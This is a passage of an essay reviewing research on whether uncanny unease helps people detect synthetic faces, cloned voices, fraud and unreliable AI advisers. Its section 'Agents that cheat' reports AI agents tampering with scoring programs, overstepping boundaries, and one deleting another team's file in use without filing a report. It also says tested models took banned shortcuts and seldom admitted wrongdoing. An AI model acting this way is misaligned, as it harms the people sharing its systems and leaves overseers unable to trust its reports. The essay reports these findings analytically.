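In *Realistic monkey body animation reveals an uncanny valley in macaque body perception*, Martini, Bognár and colleagues (2026) looked for an uncanny valley in eight male rhesus macaques. They filmed real monkeys from several angles, reconstructed the movements and used them to animate a detailed, furry computer model. They then made the model progressively cruder by removing the fur, then the colour and texture, and finally reducing it to a white wireframe. With the real footage, that gave five levels of realism. The monkeys saw a walk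 and a submissive turning movement from seven viewpoints, both moving and still, for 2.4 seconds at a time.

On average, the macaques' eyes came to rest on the grey model fewer times than on any other version. Martini and colleagues used a test that requires a significant fall followed by a significant rise, and it put the turning point at the grey model. Simple visual properties of the images didn't explain the dip. But the macaques' average fixation on the grey model was also the longest, so the dip doesn't show that they looked at it least. In a clip of fixed length, fewer fixations tend to go with longer ones.

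The dip was also in an odd place for an uncanny valley. Mori put the valley close to the fully human end, but the macaques fixated least often on a much cruder figure. Their fixations on the most realistic model were indistinguishable from those on real video. Movement did not deepen the dip either.

Siebert, Taubert and colleagues (2020), in *A Naturalistic Dynamic Monkey Head Avatar Elicits Species-Typical Reactions*, had found a similar dip with faces. Some researchers worked on both studies, and the later study used the same levels of realism as the earlier one. Eight rhesus macaques typically made 4.5 fixations on a grey face and 4.65 on a coloured but furless one, compared with about 5.25 on both the wireframe and the real animal. Siebert and colleagues conclude that abnormal features, rather than doubt about whether the face was real, put the monkeys off, because the most realistic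 artificial face caused no avoidance.

Other laboratories have had mixed results. The first study, *Monkey visual behavior falls into the uncanny valley* (Steckenfinger and Ghazanfar, 2009), found that five long-tailed macaques looked less at a realistic synthetic face than at a crude synthetic face or a real one. Critics pointed out that the crude face was grey with red pupils, so it may simply have been more interesting. *Macaque Gaze Responses to the Primatar* (2020), which used a virtual macaque head, found no difference in looking time.

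In *Monkey visual attention does not fall into the uncanny valley*, Carp, Santistevan and colleagues (2022) showed eleven rhesus macaques faces at five levels of realism, all with fur and natural colouring. They found no dip for the face as a whole and only scattered hints of one, such as fewer fixations on the eyes of the most realistic artificial face when its expression was neutral. Across the studies they compared, dips had appeared where researchers included unrealistic grey faces. The 2026 experiment fits that pattern. These dips may reflect an uncanny valley in macaques, or only a dislike of looking at grey faces.

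Even a reliable dip in gaze would be weak evidence of fear, because monkeys, like people, look away from things that bore them as well as things that frighten them. Discover's *Creepy Cyber-Monkeys Dwell in the Primate "Uncanny Valley"* raised this problem about the 2009 study, whose macaques might have been repelled by one face or merely more interested in the others. Monkeys can also look more at frightening things. In the experiment by Siebert and colleagues, they fixated more often on threatening expressions than on neutral ones, so looking less at a grey face doesn't by itself show that a monkey is afraid of it.

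Siebert and colleagues therefore looked for more direct signs. Three of their macaques made faces back at the screen. They were most likely to smack their lips, a friendly gesture, at the real monkey and the most realistic model, and most likely to make a fear grin at the furless one. This is the best evidence that any monkey felt something like unease, but it comes from only three animals. Usable heart recordings from five monkeys also suggested arousal when the grey face moved and made a threat, but the clips were too short for reliable measurements, and the researchers urge caution. Martini and colleagues reported only gaze data.

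### Babies and children

Studies of infants have the same weakness. In *Infants prefer the faces of strangers or mothers to morphed faces*, Matsuda, Okamoto and colleagues (2012) showed 51 babies aged about seven to thirteen months their mother's face, a stranger's face and an equal blend of the two. The babies looked at mothers and strangers for about the same time, and less at the blend. Blending alone doesn't seem to explain this, because babies looked just as long at a blend of two strangers as at a single stranger.

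Matsuda and colleagues suspect that babies are uneasy when they see a face that is almost their mother's. They favour this explanation because adults in a preliminary test described such faces as uncanny, but they accept that the babies may have been uninterested. There was nothing artificial about the people in the pictures. If the babies were uneasy, they were reacting to a familiar pattern that was slightly wrong, which fits the configural theory better than a theory about disease or machines.

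In *Creepiness Creeps In*, Brink, Gray and Wellman tested 240 people aged 3 to 18, mostly visitors to a natural history museum. Each child watched one of the two robot videos from Gray and Wegner's experiment, which showed either the robot's humanlike face or only its machinery, and rated how creepy or weird the robot was. Children younger than about nine found the robot about equally creepy in either video, but older children found it creepier when its face was visible.

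How much of a mind children saw in the robot also predicted how creepy they found it, and this relationship varied with age. Brink and colleagues conclude that people acquire the uncanny valley as they learn what kinds of mind machines can have. They argue that the youngest children should have shown it if it were innate.

Siebert and colleagues object that an evolved trait need not appear early. Walking, for example, isn't a cultural invention, even though babies can't do it. Their logic is right, but it also weakens the case for an innate alarm, because if an evolved response can appear early or late, finding it in young babies wouldn't prove much either. The two lines of research may also concern different feelings, since a baby who looks away from a strange face and a ten-year-old who is disturbed by a robot that seems to think could have different reasons.

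### Creepiness as uncertainty about a threat

*On the nature of creepiness* (2016), by the psychologists Francis McAndrew and Sara Koehnke, argues that creepiness comes from a different uncertainty, about whether there is anything to fear. A mugger with a gun is terrifying but not creepy, because his victim knows what the danger is. A man who stands too close to another passenger on an empty platform and smiles at the wrong moments may be harmless. Running away from him would be embarrassing, but ignoring him might be dangerous, so the passenger stays put and watches him.

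McAndrew and Koehnke asked 1,341 people what a creepy person would be like. Respondents thought the person would probably be male, and they rated clown as the creepiest occupation. Unpredictability was an important part of their description. This supports the account as a description of what people mean by "creepy", but it doesn't show that people who seem creepy are more dangerous than others. The result for clowns suggests that a costume may be enough to make someone seem creepy.

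The account fits some machines well. Someone may really not know what a companion robot is designed to get from her, or who controls it. The account fits laboratory pictures less well, since nobody looking at a photograph of a house on a laptop seriously wonders whether it will hurt them. A defender could say that the feeling arises before any such reasoning, but then it no longer depends on what the viewer is actually uncertain about.

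### The smoke-detector rule

If danger is uncertain, how likely must it be before backing away is worthwhile? Let *p* be the probability of danger, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Assume that backing away from a real danger avoids all the harm. Someone who backs away then pays *F* only if there was no danger, for an average cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Someone who stays pays *M* only if there was, for an average cost of *pM*. Backing away is better when

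(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *F* < *p*(*F* + *M*), so the rule is to react when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 99, reacting is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds 1 per cent. At exactly 1 per cent, 99 of every 100 alarms are false, on average. Together they do 99 units of harm, which equals the harm that the one true alarm prevents. When the signs of danger are stronger, a smaller share of alarms are false. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke-detector principle, because people put up with a detector that goes off when they make toast so that it will also go off in a fire.

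The unease, like the sniff test for milk, could therefore be worth heeding even if most eerie things are harmless. But the *p* in the formula is the probability of danger given that the person feels uneasy, so the feeling is useful only if danger is more likely when the person has it than when they don't.

The threshold also depends on what a person loses by backing away and how much harm backing away prevents. For the man who can't get out of bed unaided, turning away a robot may mean going without a drink. If that is a third as bad as the harm he fears, he should refuse the robot only when the chance of harm is above 25 per cent. If backing away prevents only half the harm, *M* in the formula halves, and the original 1 per cent threshold rises to about 2 per cent.

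### What an evolved origin would show

If better experiments proved the alarm theory right, they would show that the feeling had, on average, helped people's ancestors to survive and reproduce in the places where they lived. That would be some reason to look for a danger that it still detects, but machines were not among the dangers that shaped it. Motion sickness may be a similar case. In 1977 the psychologist Michel Treisman proposed that it evolved as a defence against poison, because toxins can also cause the eyes and the inner ear to give conflicting signals about movement. If he was right, a passenger's nausea on a coach comes from an ancient and valuable defence, but it is not evidence that he has eaten something poisonous.

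A feeling can also be useful without having evolved for its present purpose. An experienced cashier may notice that a forged banknote feels wrong before she can say why, although humans didn't evolve to detect forgeries. Similarly, if eeriness is a by-product of expertise with faces, it could still help someone spot a faked video. The by-product theory removes one reason to trust the feeling, but it doesn't show that the feeling is unreliable.

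Natural selection shaped this aversion through its effects on the survival and reproduction of the person who backed away and of their relatives. The misery of a healthy stranger whom everyone avoided because of a scar had little or no influence. The aversion could therefore be adaptive and still be unjust, so a designer or regulator should also weigh the harm to the people avoided.

Finally, unlike the old dangers, such as corpses, androids have makers who can find out which smile disturbed people and fix it in the next model.

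## Whether the unease picks out machines that deserve suspicion

When makers fix whatever disturbed people in the last model, the only disturbing flaws left are those they haven't noticed or can't yet repair. These flaws may be no more common in machines that deserve suspicion than in harmless ones.

Unease might warn people of artificiality, of deception, or of unreliability and danger. These can occur separately, so a feeling that detects one of them well could be useless for the others. A licensed clone of an actor's voice can read an audiobook without deceiving anyone, and a human con artist can deceive people over the telephone. A hospital's scheduling agent can announce that it is a machine, mislead nobody on purpose and still book the wrong operation.

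The *likelihood ratio* makes it possible to compare very different alarms. It is how often an alarm goes off when the danger is present, divided by how often it goes off when the danger is absent. For the sniff test for milk, it is 90 per cent divided by 5 per cent, or 18. An alarm with a ratio of 1 carries no information, however strongly someone feels it, and a ratio below 1 points the wrong way. The ratio also gives the chance that an alarm is right:

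odds of danger after the alarm = odds of danger before it × likelihood ratio

With 20 bad cartons and 980 good ones, the odds that a bad-smelling carton is bad are 20 × 18 to 980, or 18 to 49, as before.

### Synthetic faces

For *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022), Nightingale and Farid asked 315 people to sort real faces from synthetic ones, and 48 per cent of the answers were right, slightly worse than guessing. Another 219 people, who got some training and feedback after each answer, reached 59 per cent. A third group of 223 rated how trustworthy the faces looked on a seven-point scale, giving the synthetic faces an average of 4.82 and the real ones 4.48. The difference is small, but if unease warned people about synthetic faces, those faces should have received the lower ratings. Nightingale and Farid suggested that synthetic faces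 look more average, and that people trust average faces more.

Results since then range from worse than guessing to fairly good. In *Neural signatures of hyper-realistic AI-generated faces* (Proverbio and Dosaikina, 2026), 25 students recognised 33 per cent of AI faces as artificial and 62 per cent of real faces as real, which means they called 38 per cent of the real faces artificial. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, so a face that a student suspected was slightly more likely to be real than artificial.

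Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found that 165 users of a web game told AI-generated images from real ones with 54 per cent accuracy, but the images had been deliberately chosen to be difficult. Knowing a face doesn't seem to help either, since *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports a similar result for pictures of celebrities.

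The main evidence on the other side comes from *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026). In its online test, 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 each judged 20 portraits and got 85 per cent right on average. The AI portraits came from two systems available in July 2025. On phones, people identified 88 per cent of those made by Google's Imagen 3 and 80 per cent of those made by ChatGPT-4o. Volunteers found the test through social media and got a score at the end, so they may have been keener and better at it than most people, but that can't explain the whole gap between these results and earlier ones. Many earlier studies used faces from generative adversarial networks, an older technique that produces very average-looking people, whereas many of Kim and Kim's participants said they had noticed a painting-like look or odd textures. Newer pictures were apparently easier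 to spot, at least for a time.

Kim and Kim also came closer than most researchers to testing gut feeling. They asked participants which clues they had used, and "feeling/intuition" was among the most popular answers. Phone users who chose it scored 1.9 percentage points higher than others of the same age and sex who used the same other clues. This advantage disappeared when Kim and Kim also adjusted for confidence and experience with AI, but the advantage of looking at texture remained. Intuition seems to have helped little beyond what people gained by looking closely at skin.

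In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that 283 people with exceptional face-recognition skills spotted synthetic faces better than 381 people with ordinary skills. This fits the idea that expertise with faces makes small deviations noticeable, but a safeguard that works best for people with a rare talent doesn't protect many others.

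### Cloned voices and chatbots

Synthetic voices are harder to detect than synthetic faces. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) asked 172 people aged 18 to 30 to tell real faces and voices from synthetic ones. Participants classified 65 per cent of the faces correctly, but only 54 per cent of the voices, half of which were clones made with a commercial tool. The published figures imply that they called 51 per cent of the clones and 44 per cent of the real voices synthetic, a likelihood ratio of 1.2, compared with 2.2 for faces. Skill at one task hardly predicted skill at the other.

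Confidence somewhat predicted accuracy with faces but not with voices, so feeling certain that a voice is fake is little extra reason to believe it. Participants who said they had paid attention to breathing did slightly better, but designers already add breaths to synthetic speech, so this clue may not last. Ivory and colleagues point out that people in such experiments know that some items are fake. Someone who answers the phone while cooking dinner has no such warning and would probably do worse.

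*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes a large 2024 study by Frank and colleagues in several countries, in which people often did no better than chance at telling AI-generated images, audio or text from human-made ones, and tended to rate the AI versions as human. Conversation hasn't made the task much easier. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had nearly 300 people hold two five-minute text chats at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then choose the human. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, the judges chose it over the real person 73 per cent of the time.

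Unease is a sign of artificiality in the cases Mori wrote about, such as prosthetic hands and stiff androids, but people can already tell that an android at a trade fair is a machine. Unease would be most useful as a warning about a profile picture or a voice on the telephone, where it is weak or missing. In *Climbing Out of the Uncanny Valley*, the business professor Dave Harrison (2025) expects the cause of creepiness to move from obvious glitches to content that seems too polished. That is possible, but designers can add a few imperfections to make such content seem less polished.

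### What the brain notices

A defender of the unease could reply that these experiments asked people for a judgment, and that people might feel something their judgments miss. Several studies of brain activity seem to support this. In *Are you for real?*, Moshel, Robinson and colleagues (2022) tried to tell from people's brain activity whether they were looking at a real face or a realistic AI-generated one. According to the University of Sydney's *Your brain is better at busting deepfakes than you* (2022), the researchers could identify the fakes from the recordings 54 per cent of the time, better than the participants did in their own answers.

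Accuracy a few points above guessing gives people little warning. More importantly, the brain can respond differently to AI faces without unease. Proverbio and Dosaikina recorded the brain activity of 30 people, 26 of whom gave usable data, while they watched for faces with a bluish tint and had no reason to think about which were real. On average, AI and real faces produced different responses within about a fifth of a second. But several of the later responses were stronger for AI faces, and the researchers interpret these as signs of familiarity and attraction. Consistent with this, a separate group rated the AI faces as more attractive, at 3.12 out of 5 compared with 2.31 for the real ones. In one part of the analysis, the insula, which the researchers associate with bodily discomfort and aversive things, stood out only for real men's faces.

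Inferring an emotion from activity in a brain region is risky because most regions are involved in several functions. Still, the results show no sign of hidden alarm at AI faces. The brain activity may simply have been a response to better-looking faces.

In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) found no difference between AI and real faces in the three brain responses they measured in 30 people, one of which usually grows with emotional engagement. They conclude that a viewer's unease is "not a usable cue", though they base this mainly on Nightingale and Farid's trust ratings. Their brain-response result is odd because they had first used an online test with 169 people to select AI faces that viewers reliably recognised as artificial. People could apparently tell these faces from real ones when asked, but the measured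 brain responses did not differ, which is the reverse of the Sydney result. Participants' eyes did rest on AI faces for slightly shorter periods.

Studies of voices have found something similar. In *Cortical-striatal brain network distinguishes deepfake from real speaker identity*, cloned voices partly fooled 25 listeners, although activity in their auditory cortex carried information about whether a voice was a deepfake. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* that brief training changed how 30 people's brains responded to synthetic speech without making them better at telling it from real speech.

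A similar argument has come up in research on lying. In 2014 ten Brinke and colleagues reported that people detected liars better by instinct than in their stated judgements. Franz and von Luxburg reanalysed the data the following year and found no evidence of accurate detection. Two groups can differ reliably on average and still overlap too much for anyone to sort individual cases, so a difference that appears only after researchers average hundreds of recordings doesn't help someone decide whether to trust one caller.

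### Whether it detects deceit

Even if unease detected machines perfectly, it would be a poor guide to fraud. In the earlier example of 1,000 calls, 300 came from honest companies' machines and 10 from scammers with cloned voices. If a listener felt uneasy at every machine and at no human being, only 10 of the 310 calls that caused unease would be fraudulent.

To detect deceit, the unease would have to respond to the intention behind a voice, and people are bad at judging intention even in each other. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the judgements of more than 24,000 people and found that 54 per cent were correct. People recognised 47 per cent of lies but also mistook 39 per cent of true statements for lies. A judgement that someone is lying therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, about the same as for cloned voices. This is probably partly because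 liars know which signs people look for and try to control them, while nervous people who are telling the truth often show the same signs.

An experiment with cloned voices suggests that unease depends more on how well a character is made than on anyone's intentions. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) recruited 65 people from the online communities of two social media creators. Each participant watched the same animated character speak with a clone of a creator's voice and with a clone of a stranger's. The most common complaint was stiff facial movement, which some people found unsettling. It came up about as often with the familiar voice (13 times) as with the unfamiliar one (15 times). The few comments about distrust mostly concerned statements that seemed false. Nobody in the study was trying to cheat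 the participants, so it can't show how they would react to a fraudster.

Unease about a machine's conduct may be a better guide to whether it deserves suspicion than unease about its appearance. The widower who was disturbed when the agent moved from sympathy to offering a discount was responding to what it did, and an agent's conduct is harder to separate from its purpose than its face is.

### Why the doctors did better

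Gut feelings about people are sometimes useful. Van den Bruel and colleagues followed 3,890 children who saw a doctor in general practice or a similar setting in Belgium (*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, *BMJ*, 2012). After examining them, the doctors judged 3,369 not seriously ill, but six of these later went to hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had also recorded whether they felt that something was wrong, even if they couldn't say why. They had recorded this feeling for two of the six, and for 44 of the other 3,363.

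Only 2 of the 46 alarms were right, about 4 per cent. But the chance of serious infection before the alarm was less than 0.2 per cent, so it was more than twenty times as high after an alarm. The table compares this with the other judgements. The study reports the doctors' ratio, and the other ratios are calculated from the published percentages.

| Judgement | Alarm when the thing was there | Alarm when it wasn't | Likelihood ratio |
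| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI faces (Proverbio and Dosaikina) | 33% | 38% | 0.9 |
| AI faces (Ivory and colleagues) | 57% | 26% | 2.2 |
| Cloned voices (Ivory and colleagues) | 51% | 44% | 1.2 |
| Lies (Bond and DePaulo) | 47% | 39% | 1.2 |
| Serious infection (Van den Bruel and colleagues) | 33% | 1.3% | 25.5 |

The doctors' figure is imprecise because it depends on six children, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82. Even the bottom of that range is far above the other figures.

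The doctors had several advantages over someone listening to a stranger on the telephone. First, serious infection produces visible signs. The doctors had the feeling more often when a child was drowsy, didn't laugh or breathed abnormally. A fraudster, unlike an infection, deliberately hides warning signs by choosing a voice to deceive the listener and dropping any voice that makes people hang up.

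Doctors also see many children who aren't seriously ill, and sometimes learn what happened to the ones they worried about. Kahneman and Klein (2009) argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that intuition becomes reliable only where the clues are stable and people have the chance to learn them. Voice software changes every few months, so the clues to a fake voice may not last. Someone who hangs up on a suspicious caller rarely finds out who it was, so she can seldom learn from her false alarms.

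Finally, the doctors could draw on someone who knew the child. Apart from the child's condition, the strongest influence on their feeling was a parent's remark that this illness was different from earlier ones. Familiarity may also help with cloned voices. In the study by Kuch and colleagues, people who recognised a creator's voice often pointed out differences between the clone and the original. A woman might likewise notice that a caller who sounds like her brother uses her full name, which he never does. But the study's clone came from one free tool and a short recording, and the listeners were fans sitting quietly at a computer, so a frightened sister on a bad line might not notice the same things.

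### A thousand telephone calls

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 calls are fraudulent, and that today's cloned voices are clumsy enough to cause unease in 80 per cent of them. Suppose also that bad lines, unfamiliar accents and honest companies' machines cause unease in 10 per cent of the other 980 calls. Listeners would then feel uneasy during 16 fraudulent calls and 98 honest ones, so about 14 per cent of the 114 calls that caused unease would be fraudulent.

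That is a useful warning, with a likelihood ratio of 8. By the smoke-detector rule, a 14 per cent chance of losing one's savings easily justifies hanging up. The absence of unease is also informative, since only 4 of the 886 calls that cause none are fraudulent, less than half a per cent.

Suppose that fraudsters then get smoother voices, and unease occurs in only 10 per cent of frauds. The listener still has 98 false alarms, but only 2 correct ones. Fraud is then as common among the calls that make her uneasy as among all calls, 2 in 100, so her unease no longer helps her identify it. She has no way of noticing this change, because her unease is as strong as before and nearly as frequent, with 100 alarms instead of 114. If she has learned to relax when a voice sounds right, she is also worse off, because 18 frauds now sound right instead of 4.

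The voice figures from Ivory and colleagues suggest that the real situation is closer to the second case. If all 20 fraudsters used voice clones like those in the study and everyone else spoke naturally, a listener who judged as the participants did would suspect about 10 fraudulent calls and 427 honest ones. About 2.4 per cent of her suspicions would be right, compared with 2 per cent if she picked calls at random. The comparison is only rough because the participants gave a verdict rather than reporting unease.

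Making honest machines less eerie could make unease a somewhat better warning of fraud, provided fraudsters' machines did not improve too. If unease fell to 1 per cent of honest calls and stayed at 10 per cent of frauds, about 2 in 12 uneasy reactions would be justified, though the listener would still miss 18 of the 20 frauds. But fraudsters can buy the same voices as everyone else, often on the same day, so eeriness would depend more on the age of the software than on the honesty of the caller.

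### Older people

Unease might also be missing in some of the people fraudsters most want to reach. Tu, Chien and Yeh (2020), in *Age-Related Differences in the Uncanny Valley Effect*, asked 255 younger, middle-aged and older adults to rate pictures of robots. The younger and middle-aged groups showed the dip that Mori predicted, but adults over 60 did not.

Kim and Kim found that accuracy at spotting AI portraits fell by 0.6 percentage points with each year of age on phones and by 0.2 points on computers. Over a 40-year age difference, that is a drop of 24 points on a phone and 9 on a computer. Part of the decline was associated with lower confidence and less experience of AI, so it may shrink as people who grew up with these images get older. The steeper decline on phones suggests that small screens may also contribute.

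A grandmother who gets a call in a cloned version of her grandson's voice may therefore have less of a natural warning than a younger person would. This is an extrapolation, because neither study played anyone a fraudulent call. Tu and colleagues used pictures of robots, and older people may well react differently to a voice. The study also compared people of different ages at one time, so the difference could reflect their generation rather than their age. Ivory and colleagues can't settle the matter, because they excluded everyone over 30 to avoid the effects of hearing loss.

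If the result holds, it weakens the case on both sides of the design dispute. Keeping machines slightly eerie would protect older people least, so they would need some other protection. Companies that make care robots for older people would also have less reason to spend money removing an unease that many of their users don't feel.

### Agents that cheat

Unease might still track how unreliable or dangerous a machine is. Today's AI agents provide a good test because they vary widely in their conduct. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures the share of runs in which agents cheat at ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 per cent, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic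 Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, assigned to free space in storage shared by several teams, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The margins of error are wide. The result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 4.1 per cent, but could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8. Small differences in the ranking mean little, but the gap between the top and the bottom is too large for margins of that size to explain.

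A user probably couldn't see or hear that gap, though this is an inference, since no one seems to have tested it. These agents work through text and code, without a face or a voice that could seem wrong. If a company added a voice, it could use the same one for the best model and the worst. The maker's name wouldn't help much either, since Gray Swan recorded a rate of 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon, which comes from the same company as the model at the bottom. In the storage example, the user would have seen the free space she asked for.

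The way investigators find cheating supports this inference. Britain's AI Security Institute used a program to read the full record of each model's reasoning and actions, and warns that even this may have missed some cases. Asking the model is not a reliable substitute. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models the Institute tested took banned shortcuts and, when asked afterwards, called their conduct wrong less than half the time.

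Some dangers are visible. A care robot whose arm jerks may have a worn motor, and a patient who pulls away from it may avoid an injury. People also become wary of a robot that makes obvious mistakes, as they did with Pepper. In both cases, what puts people off is closely connected with the fault. With chatbots, the relationship may even be reversed. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm made more factual errors than the originals, so a user who chose the version that felt more comfortable could easily have ended up with the less accurate one.

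## Whether uneasy people check a machine's advice more carefully

Unease could protect people even if they feel it toward accurate and inaccurate machines alike. A woman who finds all medical chatbots slightly creepy might look up each dosage they give her and so catch the wrong ones. But this only works if her unease leads to *scrutiny*, meaning checking that separates good output from bad. It could instead lead to *avoidance*, in which she stops using the chatbots or discounts all their advice without checking it.

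### Checking and refusing

Suppose an AI assistant gives a shopkeeper 100 tips about his taxes, of which 80 are right. If he is comfortable with the assistant, he accepts 90 per cent of the tips. If unease makes him more reluctant to take its advice, he accepts 60 per cent. In both cases, he accepts right and wrong tips at the same rate. If unease makes him check the tips, he accepts 85 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, since his checking is imperfect.

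| Shopkeeper | Right tips accepted (of 80) | Wrong tips accepted (of 20) | Share of accepted tips that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfortable | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| Avoidant | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| Scrutinising | 68 | 6 | 92% |

The avoidant shopkeeper acts on six fewer wrong tips than the comfortable one, but also on 24 fewer right ones, and the tips he accepts are no more reliable. Only the scrutinising shopkeeper is better at telling right tips from wrong ones.

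Avoidance can still pay if mistakes are costly enough. Let *G* be the gain from a right tip and *L* the loss from a wrong one, and suppose that ignoring a tip costs nothing. The comfortable shopkeeper ends up with 72*G* − 18*L* and the avoidant one with 48*G* − 12*L*, so avoidance is better when

6*L* > 24*G*, or *L* > 4*G*

If the loss from a wrong tip (*L*) is more than four times the gain from a right one (*G*), the 20 wrong tips outweigh the 80 right ones, and he would do better to ignore the assistant altogether than to turn down tips at random. If the loss is smaller than that, he would do better to accept every tip than to turn some down at random. Checking the tips works better than comfortably accepting them once *L* is more than a third of *G*, though this leaves out the time he spends checking.

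Under the smoke-detector rule, it is sensible to hang up on a stranger who asks for money, but unwise to reject advice without checking it when it comes from a tax assistant or care robot that is usually useful.

Researchers can't tell avoidance from scrutiny just by counting how much advice people take or asking how far they trust the adviser, because both measures fall in either case. In the example, the avoidant shopkeeper accepts 60 tips and the scrutinising one 74, both fewer than the comfortable one's 90. To tell the two apart, researchers need to give people both right and wrong advice and record what they do with each.

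### What people say about eerie agents

Most research on unease and trust wasn't designed to make this distinction. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies that measured people's reactions to near-human agents along with trust or a related measure, such as credibility or willingness to follow advice. Of these, 41 tested for a connection between the two. Seventeen reported a direct effect of the uncanny valley on trust, 24 reported an effect that depended on or worked through another factor, and ten reported no effect. Ten studies are counted twice because they reported both direct and conditional effects. Another seven studies did not produce an uncanny valley.

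A count like this doesn't measure the size of the effects, and Alipour and colleagues accepted each study's own interpretation of its results. Still, 11 of the 17 studies that tested the link using direct measures of trust reported a direct effect, compared with only five of the 17 that looked at intentions, such as whether people would use the agent again. People seem more willing to say they distrust an eerie agent than to say they would refuse to use it.

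In an experiment by Stein and colleagues, 134 people watched videos of virtual agents. The viewers found an agent eerier when it combined a humanlike body with a simple algorithm, but they weren't significantly less willing to use it again.

Some of the effects on trust look like avoidance. Weisman and Peña showed people an AI-generated talking head with the viewer's own face. Viewers found it eerie, and that feeling lowered their trust in AI-generated messages, though the face had no bearing on whether a message was true. Jung and colleagues showed 505 people pictures of five increasingly humanlike robots and described each as either a tutor or a hotel clerk. Trust dipped for both jobs, but less for the tutor. If unease made people careful about what a robot told them, one might expect a larger dip for the tutor, since a tutor's mistakes can be harder to spot than a clerk's.

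The review's closest evidence of scrutiny comes from an experiment that didn't depend on unease. Kulms and Kopp found that how much people relied on an agent's advice during a task depended mainly on how good the advice was. Seeing the agent as a computer, a virtual character or a human made no difference to their reliance, although they reported more trust in the more humanlike agents.

The review also found serious gaps in the methods. Of the 53 studies, 46 measured trust only through people's own reports. In 42, people judged pictures, videos or transcripts without interacting with a machine. Only seven studies measured behaviour, and five of those used pictures or hypothetical scenarios. In the other two, people played live games with a robot, but the researchers were studying how competent it seemed. Alipour and colleagues conclude that no study had measured trust objectively in a live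 encounter.

In one of the live studies, Paetzel and Castellano had 48 people play a guessing game with a robot whose face was meant to be uncanny. The players' sense of uncanniness fell significantly after the robot introduced itself, before the game began. If unease fades that quickly, much of it may be gone by the time a robot gives any advice.

### Money for robots

The best-known behavioural evidence comes from an online investment game in *Navigating a social world with robot partners* (Mathur and Reichling, 2015). The researchers collected pictures of 80 real robot faces from internet searches. One group rated how human each face looked, and another group of 342 people rated how friendly or creepy the robot would be to deal with. As the faces became more human, the friendliness ratings rose, fell well below neutral and then recovered, which Mori had predicted.

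In the game, each player received some imaginary money and decided how much of it to send to the robot in the picture. The experimenter would triple that amount, and the robot would choose how much to return. A player who sent 60 of 100 units would give the robot 180. If the robot returned half, the player would finish with 130, and if it returned nothing, with 40. Sending money pays only if the robot returns more than a third of what it receives. Atlas of Science's *New study of robot faces helps resolve debate over “Uncanny Valley”* reports that the researchers promised players a real bonus for doing well, which gave them a reason to take the game seriously.

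Players sent less to fairly humanlike robots than to mechanical ones, and sent the most to the most humanlike. But Discover's *When Does an Android Become a Creepazoid?* reports that this valley disappeared when the researchers looked only at robots with unemotional faces, and that a further test with digitally edited faces didn't reproduce it. The valley for friendliness appeared in both checks.

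Alipour and colleagues describe the result differently, saying that it was independent of emotion and was confirmed with the edited faces. The account in Discover is probably more reliable, since it includes comments from Mathur, who called trust "more context-dependent" than liking. Atlas of Science also describes the effect on trust as weaker and sensitive to the robots' expressions.

Even a very robust uncanny valley in this game would be evidence only that players avoid creepy robots. They saw only a face, so they had nothing to check. Sending less money to a creepy robot is a good decision only if creepy robots return less, and players had no way to find out whether they do.

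### Eerie advisers

Patel and MacDorman (2015) presented 426 undergraduates in the American Midwest with an ethical dilemma, followed by an authority figure's advice either to disclose sensitive information or to keep it private. Some students saw a recording of a person and others saw a computer-animated double, which moved either smoothly or jerkily. The students found the animated figure significantly eerier, but only the advice changed their opinions about the dilemma, not how the figure looked or moved.

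These students felt more unease but deferred to the advice just as much, so they showed no sign of avoidance. The experiment couldn't fully test whether unease made them check the advice more carefully, because an ethical dilemma has no agreed answer to score the advice against. But if the eerie figure had prompted students to think the dilemma through for themselves, its advice would probably have influenced them less.

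Dai and MacDorman showed 441 people a virtual doctor at five levels of realism, with either a good or a poor bedside manner. Before the consultation, people rated the 3D-animated versions as eerier than the cartoon and the real doctor. After it, eeriness had no significant effect on their intention to follow the doctor's advice, but a good bedside manner strengthened that intention.

An eerie doctor didn't put patients off the treatment, which may reassure designers but should worry anyone who relies on unease to keep patients careful.

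Unease is more likely to affect behaviour when people can leave. In *Understanding the Uncanny*, Strait and colleagues showed 72 people 60 pictures of robots and humans for 12 seconds each, with a button to end the encounter early. They collected eeriness ratings, counted how often people pressed the button and asked why they pressed it. They report a clear uncanny valley, and people's existing attitudes towards robots didn't explain their aversion.

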